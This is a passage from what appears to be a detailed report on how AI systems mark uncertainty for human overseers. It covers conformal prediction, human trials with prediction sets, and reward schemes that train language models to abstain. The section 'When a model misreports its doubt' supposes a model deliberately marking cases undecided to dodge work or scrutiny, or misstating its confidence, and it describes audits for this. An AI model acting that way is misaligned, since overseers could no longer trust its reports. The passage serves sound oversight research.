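It is natural to assume that with 90% set coverage, a single answer is right 90% of the time. Take 100 yes-or-no cases in which 60 sets hold one answer and 40 hold both. A set with both answers can't miss the truth. If ten sets miss, all ten are among the 60 single answers, of which only 50, or 83%, are correct. If only 20 sets held a single answer, half of those answers would be wrong, and the overseer could do as well by tossing a coin. In general, for yes-or-no questions:

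error rate of single answers = (share of sets that miss − share of empty sets) / share of single-answer sets

If the system answers only when the set holds a single answer, this error rate is its selective risk. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues work out the theory and point out that earlier papers used several different formulas, which are at best approximately right for the usual split procedure. They suggest plotting the error rate against the share of rejected cases so that a user can choose an acceptable combination. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) instead presents a method for producing more single-answer sets at the same set coverage. In the yes-or-no example, this would also make the single answers more reliable, since ten errors among 80 single answers leave 87.5% correct.

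The guarantee also averages over the calibration samples the designer might have drawn. With 99 calibration cases, a system's long-run set coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. With nine, about 13% of samples would produce a system whose set coverage is below 80%. Yet the formal guarantee is the same for nine cases as for 9,000, and *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that this may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on calibration sets that are too small. The 90% also does not apply to any particular patient's set, so the sets are not "personalized" measures of uncertainty, although Hullman and colleagues note that applied papers sometimes describe them that way.

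### New kinds of cases and neglected groups

The argument from ranks requires exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering of the 99 old cases and the new one must be equally probable. If attackers find a new way to hide malicious code after the designer has collected the calibration cases, the data are no longer exchangeable. The new attacks will tend to have high scores, and the sets will omit the correct label for more of them than the guarantee allows.

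Hullman and colleagues describe two families of repairs. One weights some calibration cases more than others, which requires knowing how the data have changed. The other adjusts the cut-off in response to recent errors, which requires learning the correct answers soon afterwards. A team that screens code may learn them months later or never, and neither repair would catch the first attacks of a new kind.

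Even with exchangeable data, coverage can be much lower for some groups than the average. Suppose 80% of changes are in a common programming language, where set coverage is 95%, and the other 20% are in a rare one, where it is 70%. The average is still 90%. The standard remedy, Mondrian conformal prediction, computes a separate cut-off for each group from that group's calibration cases. This requires more data, because 99 cases spread over ten groups leave about ten for each. A guarantee for each individual case is provably impossible without assumptions about how the data arise, so a designer cannot reach one by dividing the groups further.

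Good overall coverage can hide poor coverage of rare answers, just as it can for rare groups. When attacks are rare, a system that calls every change harmless scores well on both set coverage and selective risk. The designer can calibrate separately on harmful changes if enough of them are available. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026), which classifies Parkinsonian disorders, measures set coverage separately for each of three diagnoses.

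### Combining the guarantee with costs

A 10% error rate guaranteed by conformal prediction gives every error the same weight, however serious it is. Three-way decision sets its zones (accept, reject or defer) according to the loss from each kind of error, but it doesn't guarantee an error rate. *Three-way decision and conformal prediction* (Campagner, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) shows how to convert each method into the other.

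Three-way decisions can be converted into conformal sets by using the classifier's loss on each past case as the score in the conformal procedure. This bounds how often the original classifier's answers miss the truth. The reverse conversion runs conformal prediction at every possible error rate, producing nested sets that range from the empty set to the set of all answers. Each set has its own bound on the chance of a miss. Combining that bound with the costs gives an upper limit on the set's expected loss, and the method picks the set with the lowest limit.

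A classifier that goes through both conversions comes out unchanged if it was accurate enough. Suppose the first conversion method is used on yes-or-no questions, both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and abstaining is 20% as bad as a mistake. Single answers then stay the same as long as the classifier was wrong on at most 20% of past cases. Above that, abstaining appears better than either answer, and the correction replaces single answers with both "yes" and "no".

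Campagner and colleagues also tested the methods on 12 public datasets with two kinds of classifier. They found no significant difference in accuracy between the three-way classifiers and the versions corrected by conformal prediction, as the theory would suggest for reasonably accurate classifiers. All of these did better than ordinary classifiers that always give one answer. The researchers did not find this surprising, since they measured accuracy by the same loss that the three-way classifiers minimise. Designers can thus set thresholds based on costs and also have an error bound, though the bound still holds only on average and requires new cases to resemble old ones.

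### Abstention by language models

A language model that writes free text has no fixed list of answers to choose from. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) builds a list by asking the model the same question many times and ranking the answers by frequency. The prediction set contains the most frequent answers, and the calibration cases determine how many it needs. Multiple-choice questions already come with a list. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) calibrates on 30% of each medical dataset, aims for 90% set coverage on the rest, and uses set size to measure the model's uncertainty.

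These guarantees still concern sets, while most users want to know whether the answer they received is right. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) presents a method in which a model either answers or abstains. The method offers one guarantee about how often the model answers and another about the probability that an answer it gives is correct. On average over six datasets, 75.0% of the answers given were correct, the best result among the methods compared. With one in four wrong, most of the answers would deserve "possible" rather than "certain" in the three-mark scheme.

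### What people do with a set

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial with 450 paid participants. Some named an object in a photograph taken from an awkward angle and shown for 0.22 seconds. Others identified the emotion in a Reddit comment, and others identified the kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers calibrated the conformal sets to contain the correct answer about as often as the lists of three did.

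Participants were more accurate with conformal sets than with sets of three answers on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. On the emotion task, they got 59.1% right instead of 55.4%. The conformal sets were also shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers, and they helped most when they contained only one. So the trial mainly shows that it helps to shorten the list when the model is confident. It provides little evidence about abstention, because participants had to choose an answer every time. On two of the tasks, including the emotion task, the model's top answer alone was right more often than people with any of the aids.

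No group in the trial saw probabilities. The researchers withheld the model's scores and its ranking of the answers to isolate the effect of the set. The result therefore can't show whether prediction sets are better than probabilities.

In a second series of trials, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested the repair for neglected groups, which uses a separate cut-off for each group to give them all the same set coverage. Conformal sets improved people's accuracy more on some groups of cases than on others, and the separate cut-offs made these differences larger. This is probably because a difficult group needs longer sets to reach the same coverage, and people do worse with longer sets. The researchers recommend making the sets equally long across groups instead.

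### How to act on several possible answers

Hullman and colleagues raise a more basic objection. A prediction set doesn't show which of its members is likelier, so even a perfectly rational user has no single best way to respond. Suppose half of the patients with certain symptoms have condition A, a third have B and a sixth have C. A system with 95% coverage returns the set of B and C. One doctor might keep the original odds between B and C, and put B at 63%, C at 32% and A at 5%. Another might assume B and C are equally likely and put each at 50%. A third might ignore the odds and treat whichever condition would be worse to miss.

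The 5% for condition A comes from applying the 95% to this particular set, which the guarantee doesn't support. To respond correctly, the doctor would have to know how often each condition was the true one when the system returned exactly this set, and few doctors would have such records. With a calibrated probability and no other information about the patient, the doctor only has to weigh that probability against the consequences of each choice.

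Some theorists have replied by specifying the user's goal. Hullman and colleagues report a proof by Kiyani and others that someone who wants to limit the worst-case loss does best by preparing for the worst member of the set. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) derives the rule that minimises expected loss when the data are as unfavourable as the set's coverage permits. These results give cautious users a definite rule, but the 2026 paper also accepts that anyone who wants the lowest average loss should act directly on calibrated probabilities, if they are available.

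The objection is weaker for yes-or-no questions when the overseer can check a case. In the code-screening example, examining a change incurs a loss of 2 whether or not it is harmful, so a cautious overseer who sees both answers will examine it. Single answers are more dangerous, because an overseer who assumes they are correct will clear every change marked "harmless". If one in six of those answers were wrong, as in the example with 60 single answers, clearing them would incur an average loss of about 17 per change.

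Hullman and colleagues don't conclude that designers should abandon prediction sets, since people may not make ideal use of probabilities either. A set can also save effort by narrowing a long list of possibilities. Whether this benefit makes up for the missing probabilities is an empirical question.

### Sets compared with probabilities

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, made this comparison with 600 participants. Each person chose labels for 16 images from a list of 1,000, and 12 of the images were heavily distorted, for example by blur or artificial snow. One group had no help. The other three groups each saw one type of prediction: the model's top answer with its probability, its ten most likely answers with their probabilities, or a conformal set with a target coverage of 95%.

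Overall, people got 41% right without help, 63% with the top answer, 64% with ten answers and 66% with sets. The small differences between the three aids conceal large ones for particular kinds of images:

| Images | Top answer with probability | Ten answers with probabilities | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted, hard, shorter sets | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Distorted, easy | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
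| Distorted, hard, shorter sets | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Distorted, hard, longer sets | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Probabilities worked better on the easy distorted images and sets on the hard ones, so the overall ranking depends on the mix of images the researchers chose. On the hard distorted images, the sets contained the true label 90% of the time, while the lists of ten contained it for 60% of the images with shorter sets and only 20% of those with longer ones. The sets achieved this by being very long, averaging about 30 and 91 labels in the two groups, so some of their benefit may come from the extra labels rather than from the absence of probabilities. On the images with the longest sets, people without any help did just as well as those given sets, at 52.2%.

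The probabilities were also the raw outputs of a neural network. They were well calibrated on undistorted images but unreliable on the hard, distorted ones. The researchers did not recalibrate them, but suggest comparing sets with recalibrated probabilities in future work. The experiment thus supports sets over miscalibrated probabilities, which are a realistic problem, but it is weak evidence against calibrated ones.

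Two later papers offer related evidence but don't make this comparison. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) reuses human answers on 1,200 noisy images, with different people seeing sets of 1 to 16 labels for each image. Such data can show how the size of a set affects decisions, but not how a set compares with a probability. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (2025), nurses rated several displays. They consistently found the conformal intervals clear, trustworthy and useful, and had mixed opinions of the plain model prediction. These ratings don't show whether the nurses would have made better decisions with the intervals. Opinions and performance differed in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where participants were willing to pay an average of $1.84 for the ten answers with probabilities and $1.78 for the sets, although they earned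 slightly more with the sets.

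## Training language models to mark what they do not know

In the methods discussed so far, a threshold outside the model determines which cases are marked undecided. A language model can also mark cases itself by writing "I don't know" instead of an answer. These marks help an overseer only if premise 1 holds, that is, if they fall on the cases the model would otherwise get wrong. Ordinary training does little to teach a model to mark those cases, and several research groups have tried to fix this by changing the reward.

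### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open language model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. They attribute such errors partly to pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has rarely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, their theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

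Later training could teach the model to decline these questions. But developers compare models on benchmarks, most of which give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. A guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore earns 0.01 points on average, more than the zero for "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives partial credit at best. Training often uses the same kind of score as its reward.

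Their remedy is to state a threshold t in the question and to score accordingly: 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a loss of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, the average score for giving it is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. The loss is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.) The scheme is Chow's rule with the penalty on mistakes instead of on rejections. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a mistake does, which differs between uses. They settle for a somewhat arbitrary threshold, stated openly so that developers know what the test rewards. They also want the main benchmarks to adopt the scheme, because a separate test for made-up answers would change little while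 the leaderboards still reward guessing.

### A score for three marks

The same reasoning works for "certain", "possible" and "indeterminate". Suppose an answer marked "certain" earns 1 if right and loses 3 if wrong, an answer marked "possible" earns or loses 0.5, and "indeterminate" earns 0. The average scores are then:

| Chance that the answer is right | "Certain" | "Possible" | "Indeterminate" |
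|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −1.8 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 60% | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

"Certain" scores 4p − 3 on average, "possible" scores p − 0.5, and "indeterminate" scores 0. "Indeterminate" therefore scores highest when p is below 0.50, "possible" when p is between 0.50 and 0.83, and "certain" when p is above 0.83. "Certain" scores higher than "indeterminate" once p exceeds 0.75, but it doesn't match "possible" until 0.83.

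A designer can set the two thresholds anywhere by adjusting how much each step up in confidence adds to the gain for a right answer and the loss for a wrong one. Going from "possible" to "certain" adds 0.5 to the gain and 2.5 to the loss, so it raises the expected score only if the odds of being right are better than 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%.

For code screening, this score would never produce an "indeterminate", because the likelier of two answers always has a probability of at least 50%. Scoring that gives the 70% and 95% thresholds of the earlier example could award a "possible" answer 0.5 when right and −1.17 when wrong, and a "certain" answer 1 when right and −10.67 when wrong. The training experiments below all use a simpler scheme, in which the model either answers or abstains, so they are evidence about the "indeterminate" mark and only indirectly about the line between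 "certain" and "possible".

### Telling a model the penalty

The simplest way to use such a score is to put it in the prompt. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested this on 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1. The prompt offered "I don't know" as an option and stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, or no penalty. No model abstained on any of 1,273 medical exam questions, whatever the penalty, although the models got between 6% and 36% wrong. On school mathematics they abstained on fewer than 1% of problems in most cases. The prompt had more effect on graduate-level science questions, where the models' accuracy ranged from 24% to 74%. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of these with no stated penalty and on 20.8% with a penalty of 100. With a penalty that high, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being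 right is above 99%, so GPT-4o still abstained far too rarely. In one case DeepSeek's V3 model wrote in its reasoning that "I don't know" would be safest, but it still gave an answer, which was wrong.

All 11 models are older than the leading models of late 2026, which may abstain more. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers a somewhat newer comparison on the benchmark AbstentionBench. Its own open model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained to abstain, did better than three commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on questions whose answers nobody knows. The measure combines how many unanswerable questions a model declines with how many of its abstentions are justified. The commercial models knew many more facts, but knowing more evidently did not make them better at abstaining, which fits the results of the patient-record audits.

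A different prompt can make a model abstain often. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each. When it had to choose one, it got 63.7% right. They then added a fifth option for abstaining, with a warning that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". With this prompt, GPT-4o got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%.

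Kumaran and colleagues had measured the model's confidence beforehand from the probabilities it gave to the four options. Confidence predicted these abstentions about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or its topic and wording did. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. To test whether confidence causes abstention, they used Gemma 3 27B, an open model whose internal activity they could change. They computed the average difference in activity between high-confidence and low-confidence cases, then added or subtracted it while the model ran. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest shift towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time with the strongest shift towards high confidence.

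Abstention was linked to the model's confidence, but the marks were still badly placed. GPT-4o abstained on more than half of the questions, and accuracy on the rest rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Assuming it would have repeated its earlier answers, it would have been right on roughly 60% of the questions it declined. An overseer who received those questions as "indeterminate" would have been checking cases only a little harder than the ones the model answered. The model's own probabilities separated right from wrong answers much better, but its abstentions followed them only loosely. It shifted gradually from abstaining to answering around 77% confidence, so it gave many low-confidence answers and withheld many high-confidence ones.

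### Rewarding abstention in training

In the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, the model answers each training question several times. A program or another model grades the answers, and the algorithm makes those that scored above the group's average more likely. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes only the grades, giving +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Pan and colleagues point out that this fixes the threshold for answering at 50%, since an answer with probability p of being right scores 2p − 1 on average, which is above 0 only when p is above 50%.

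Wei and colleagues trained two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on CRAG, a collection of factual questions. For the larger one, Llama 3.1 8B, with retrieved documents to consult, the results on CRAG were:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 47% |
| Reward for right answers only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| Reward with neutral abstention | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 26% |

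The model's share of right answers was 3.7 points lower than with ordinary reward training, but it made half as many mistakes. On the hardest questions, which almost no method got right, it abstained 84.5% of the time. This is good evidence for premise 1 on the kind of question the model trained on.

Results were weaker on other datasets. With documents to consult, the same model got 15.0% of MuSiQue's multi-step questions right and 15.9% wrong. Fewer than half of its answers were therefore right, although a model that follows a 50% threshold should get at least half right on any set of questions. Without documents, only a third of its answers were right. It still made far fewer mistakes on MuSiQue than before training, when it got 73.0% wrong with documents. On school mathematics, mistakes fell from 16.3% to 12.7% with no loss of right answers.

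Mohamadi and colleagues used a method they call Reinforced Hesitation to train several models, each with a different penalty for mistakes. For a 4-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.8%. Abstention rose from almost nothing to 34.4%, and right answers fell from 88.5% to 62.9%.

They also chained the models together, giving each problem to the most cautious model first and, if it abstained, to the next most cautious. Their figures imply that when the most cautious model abstained and the next one answered, the answer was right about 88% of the time. The most cautious model was still right to decline these problems, because its penalty of 10 for a wrong answer sets the threshold for answering at 91%. On 4.6% of the problems, the first four models all abstained, and the last model, which had trained with no penalty,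 got only about a third of those right. The abstentions therefore tracked difficulty quite well. But an overseer would have to know the penalty to interpret them, because "I don't know" from the most cautious model often means that it would probably have been right.

A strict threshold can leave a model answering very few questions. A smaller model trained on medical questions got 50.1% right with no penalty for wrong answers. With a loss of 5 for each wrong answer, it answered only 7.3% of the questions and got 87.0% of those right. This caution carried over to a new format, longer questions from a different exam that it had not trained on, where it answered 5.6% and got 85.7% of those right. With a loss of 10, it abstained on almost everything. That may have been the best policy, since no version of the model had reached the 91% accuracy needed to justify answering at that loss.

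A designer can also leave the loss for mistakes alone and change the reward for abstaining. If that reward is r, and right and wrong answers score +1 and −1, answering pays when 2p − 1 is greater than r, so the threshold is (1 + r)/2. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tried four values on medical questions with four options, using IBM's Granite with 2 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 billion:

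| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Granite abstained | Qwen3 abstained | Qwen3 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 39.3% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% | 33.3% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% | 27.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% | 10.3% |

The first row matches the theory, since even a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. The test set had only about 100 questions, so a figure near 50% could be off by ten percentage points, but the trend is much larger. A reward that leads one model to abstain moderately often leads the other to stop answering, so a designer who copies a reward from a published experiment has to measure the abstention rate again.

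Granite's behavior in the last row is also hard to defend as rational. With a reward of 0, it still answered about a fifth of the questions and got 71% of those right. That is above the last row's 65% threshold, so it should have kept answering them there.

### Models that stop answering

*KARL* (Gao, Huang et al., 2026) explains how a model can end up abstaining on everything. Early in training, the model gets many questions wrong every time, so many groups contain only mistakes and abstentions. In those groups, abstaining always scores above average. They outnumber the groups that contain both abstentions and right answers, so the model learns to abstain before it learns to answer. Once every response in a group is "I don't know", all the scores are the same and the model has nothing more to learn from. When Gao and colleagues used TruthRL's reward with small training batches, the abstention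 rate quickly reached 100% and stayed there.

Less extreme training runs still reduced the share of right answers. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained this way on questions people typed into Google, its right answers fell from 38.7% to 34.9% and its wrong answers from 55.3% to 11.5%. On biomedical questions outside the training data, its right answers fell from 55.8% to 39.0%.

KARL rewards abstention only when none of the answers in the group is right, and otherwise penalizes it as heavily as a mistake. In the first stage of training, half of the data uses the ordinary reward for right answers, under which groups with no right answers have no effect. The second stage uses the new reward for all of the data. After both stages, the model got 42.7% of the Google questions right and 16.7% wrong, and 57.7% of the biomedical questions right and 9.5% wrong.

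However, this reward also lowers the threshold for abstaining. Suppose a group has eight responses and seven of them are answers, each with a 20% chance of being right. At least one will be right about 79% of the time, and the abstention will then count as a mistake. Abstaining therefore earns a higher average reward than answering only if the chance of a right answer is below about 20%, compared with 50% for TruthRL. Consistent with this, KARL's model answered 67% of the biomedical questions and was wrong in 14% of its answers, while the model trained with TruthRL's reward answered 43% and was wrong in 9% of its answers. Much of KARL's advantage may come from answering more often, and less of it from choosing better when to abstain. Users who want few mistakes might well prefer the model trained with TruthRL's reward.

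The opposite failure is a model that never abstains. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that a model already shows occasionally. Jha and colleagues found that Granite answered "I don't know" on 0.03% of open-ended mathematics problems before reinforcement learning and on none afterward. They had more success when they first trained the model on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this model abstained on 39% of problems. Wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, and right answers fell from 46% to 35%. Because the replacements were random, they could not have taught the model when to abstain, so it must have learned that from the reward.

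### Trained abstention and trained confidence

The alternative is to train the model to state a probability with each answer and to apply a threshold afterwards. The reward for this follows from the scores above. The three-mark score is the sum of two scores with one threshold each. At 50%, a right answer earns 0.5 and a wrong one loses 0.5. At 83%, a right answer earns 0.5 and a wrong one loses 2.5. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, average such scores over every threshold from 0 to 1, assuming that the model answers whenever its stated probability c reaches the threshold. The average comes to

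2c − c² for a right answer, and −c² for a wrong one

A model that states confidence c and has a true chance q of being right scores 2cq − c² on average, which is highest when c equals q. If its chance of being right is 70%, it scores 0.49 on average by stating 70%, 0.45 by stating 90% and 0.40 by stating 100%. Three marks and a stated probability are therefore coarse and fine versions of the same scoring scheme.

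Wu and colleagues adopted this reward after a more direct approach failed. They had put a random threshold in each training prompt and penalized mistakes by Kalai and colleagues' formula, hoping to get one model that would follow any threshold. The trained model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, and it abstained too much even at a threshold of zero. The version with stated probabilities worked better. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems, abstention raised the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over all thresholds, by 0.806 for their model with 4 billion parameters and by 0.207 for GPT-5. If these are natural logarithms, the ratio grew by a factor of 2.2 for the small model and 1.2 for GPT-5. Each gain is measured from the model's own starting point, so these figures don't show that the small model made fewer mistakes.

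The ability also carried over to a new subject, although the small model had trained only on mathematics. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was about as small as for Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It answered far fewer questions correctly than they did.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why the direct approach had failed. The usual algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has four abstentions, which score 0, and four mistakes. At a threshold of 50%, a mistake scores −1, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each abstention ends up at +1 and each mistake at −1. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake scores −9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5,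 so the results are again +1 and −1 because the division cancels the effect of the threshold. The size of the penalty can matter only in groups that contain right answers, mistakes and abstentions, and those were rare.

He and colleagues leave out the division. They also shrink the scores for high thresholds as training proceeds, since a few very large penalties would otherwise dominate. After this training, a single model with 4 billion parameters adjusted how often it abstained to the threshold in its prompt. Across eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge, its average abstention rate rose from about 19% at a threshold of 10% to about 49% at a threshold of 90%. Its average accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, which is still below the 90% requested, so users cannot take the threshold literally.

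Three of these studies compare abstaining with stating probabilities on the same data. Stated probabilities did better in Wu and colleagues' comparison, but the flaw that He and colleagues identified weakened Wu and colleagues' abstaining model. He and colleagues compared their own abstaining model with one trained using RLCR, a method from Damani and colleagues' *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) that trains models to state their confidence. The two were about equally well calibrated at 4 billion parameters. At 30 billion, the abstaining model was overconfident less often and had the better overall score.

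Mohamadi and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison, also against RLCR, on 2,538 competition mathematics problems. For each loss, they took the model trained with that loss and compared it with a single RLCR model that answered only if its stated confidence reached the matching threshold:

| Loss for a mistake | Threshold | Trained abstention: right / wrong / abstained | Stated confidence: right / wrong / abstained |
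|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5 / 11.4 / 0.1 | 88.7 / 11.3 / 0.0 |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6 / 6.3 / 6.1 | 87.3 / 7.4 / 5.3 |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8 / 6.1 / 8.2 | 80.9 / 5.8 / 13.2 |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8 / 5.2 / 13.0 | 80.9 / 5.8 / 13.3 |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9 / 2.8 / 34.4 | 42.7 / 2.6 / 54.7 |

The routes perform almost equally well when the penalty for mistakes is small. At a penalty of 10, the abstaining model gives 20 points more right answers for about the same number of mistakes. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that a model trained only to decide has an easier task than one that must get every probability right. Charoenphakdee and colleagues made the same argument for learned rejectors.

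Part of the difference arose because the RLCR model slightly understated its confidence in many answers. Its results are almost identical at thresholds of 67% and 83%, so it hardly ever stated a confidence between them, but about 41% of all its answers fell between 83% and 91%. The table implies that 92% of those answers were right, so they belonged just above the 91% threshold. If the designer had noticed this and kept them, the RLCR model's score at a loss of 10 would have risen from 17 to about 23 points per 100 problems. The abstaining model scored about 35, so correcting the stated confidence would have closed about a third of the gap without any retraining.

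The table also compares five abstaining models with one RLCR model. If mistakes turn out to be harmless, the user of the RLCR model can remove the threshold and get 89% right, while the model trained with a loss of 10 gets only 63%. The abstaining models did better when mistakes were more harmful than their training assumed. The model trained with a loss of 1 would have scored 25 at a loss of 10, more than RLCR did at its matching threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model with the loss stated in the prompt, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 points, compared with 34 points across the separate models. The result from He and colleagues suggests that better training can reduce this disadvantage.

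There is less evidence on new subjects. Mohamadi and colleagues compared trained abstention with trained confidence only on mathematics, and their medical models had no RLCR counterpart. The benchmarks used by He and colleagues include subjects outside the training data, but the overall averages don't show performance on those subjects separately. Neither method has been shown to transfer better than the other.

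For premise 1, which route is chosen seems to matter less than whether anyone has trained and checked the model for the purpose. Both routes reduce errors substantially at a moderate threshold. At strict thresholds, abstention currently gives better results on mathematics, but the overseer receives only a mark, and the threshold may be hard to change.

### When a model misreports its doubt

A capable model might deliberately misplace a mark. It might call a case "indeterminate" to save work or keep its answer from scrutiny, or state a probability that differs from its own best estimate. None of the experiments above shows a model doing this, but some of them show abstentions that have little to do with missing knowledge. Mohamadi and colleagues read 44 abstentions on logic puzzles, and in 59% of them the model cited time or effort, for example that the puzzle was "taking too long". A model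 trained with no penalty solved one of the puzzles on every attempt. The model trained with a loss of 10 abstained on 72% of its attempts at the same puzzle, once after following the same reasoning to within a step of the solution. The prompt told the models to abstain if they could not finish within a length limit, so they may have been following instructions. But to an overseer, such a mark would look the same as one that reflects real ignorance.

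An auditor can look for unjustified abstention by making the model answer the cases it declined and comparing those answers with the truth. Wu and colleagues require the share of declined cases that the model would have got right to be below the threshold. Suppose the code-screening system marks 100 changes as indeterminate under a 70% threshold, but gets 90 of them right when made to answer. If each answer had at most a 70% chance of being right, a result that high would be extremely unlikely. The truth about declined cases is often available because overseers examine them anyway. But the test depends on answers from the same model, and if those are also poor, the auditor cannot tell from the outcomes whether the model was unable to do better or was holding back. A comparison with another model of similar ability may help.

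An auditor can detect false probabilities without a second answer, by comparing them with outcomes. If 20 of 100 changes with a stated 1% chance of harm prove harmful, the stated probabilities are far too low, and if only 5 of 100 with a stated 40% chance do, they are far too high. The auditor can run this check at every level of probability, whereas a mark shows only which side of a threshold the system put the case on. Outcomes are hard to learn, though, because overseers clear changes with a stated 1% chance of harm without reading them. The auditor has to examine a random sample of the cleared changes, which must be large because so few of them are harmful.

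A constant forecast can pass a calibration check, so the auditor also has to track whether the probabilities still separate harmful changes from harmless ones as well as they did before. The Brier score would show a decline in that separation.

Kalai et al. propose an audit of abstention that doesn't require the model to state a probability. The auditor asks the same questions under several confidence thresholds and compares the rates of right and wrong answers. As the threshold rises, the model should answer fewer questions and get more of those right. The model trained by He et al. does this, but its accuracy is only 81% at a 90% threshold, so it still answers too often there, for reasons the audit would not reveal.

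All of these checks apply to groups of cases. A model could honestly mark a change "indeterminate" when it could have classified it, or honestly give a 1% probability of harm to a change that proves harmful. Outcomes alone cannot show whether a single report like this was honest.

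## What is lost when a probability becomes a zone

The second premise of the case for marks is that an overseer loses little of what they need when a mark replaces the probability. If the zone's boundaries reflect how the overseer weighs the possible outcomes, the mark is enough to choose an action, because every case in the zone calls for the same one. The overseer loses information they need if they weigh the outcomes differently or have evidence of their own to add.

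### What a rational reader can do with the number

An overseer who sees "25%" and knows the designer's rule can work out that the mark would have been "possible: harmless". They could then ignore the number and act on the mark, so a rational overseer never does worse with the number than with the mark. The statistician David Blackwell built a general theory on this observation in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). He counts one source of information as more informative than another if, whatever the possible actions and their losses, every average loss achievable with the second is also achievable with the first. This holds whenever someone can produce the second from the first, by a fixed rule or with the help of a random draw, without learning anything more about the case. Marks derived from the probability by a fixed rule meet this condition.

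Blackwell also proved the converse for questions with two possible answers, such as harmful or harmless. If the marks cannot be derived from the probability, they are better for at least one decision. The theorem therefore gives no general ranking between a model trained to abstain and a separate model trained to state its confidence, since neither output is derived from the other. Nor does it rank the marks against the probability when a system reserves "indeterminate" for code that its scanners cannot parse, because the probability may not reveal that parsing failed.

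Another of Blackwell's theorems shows that the finer signal keeps its advantage when the reader adds independent evidence. Suppose two changes have a 0.1% and a 1.5% chance of harm, and both are marked "certain: harmless". The overseer then learns that someone has stolen the laptop of the programmer who wrote both, which multiplies the odds of harm by ten. The probabilities rise to about 1% and 13%. If an examination costs 2, as in the earlier example, the overseer should still clear the first change but examine the second, and they can't tell which is which from the marks alone.

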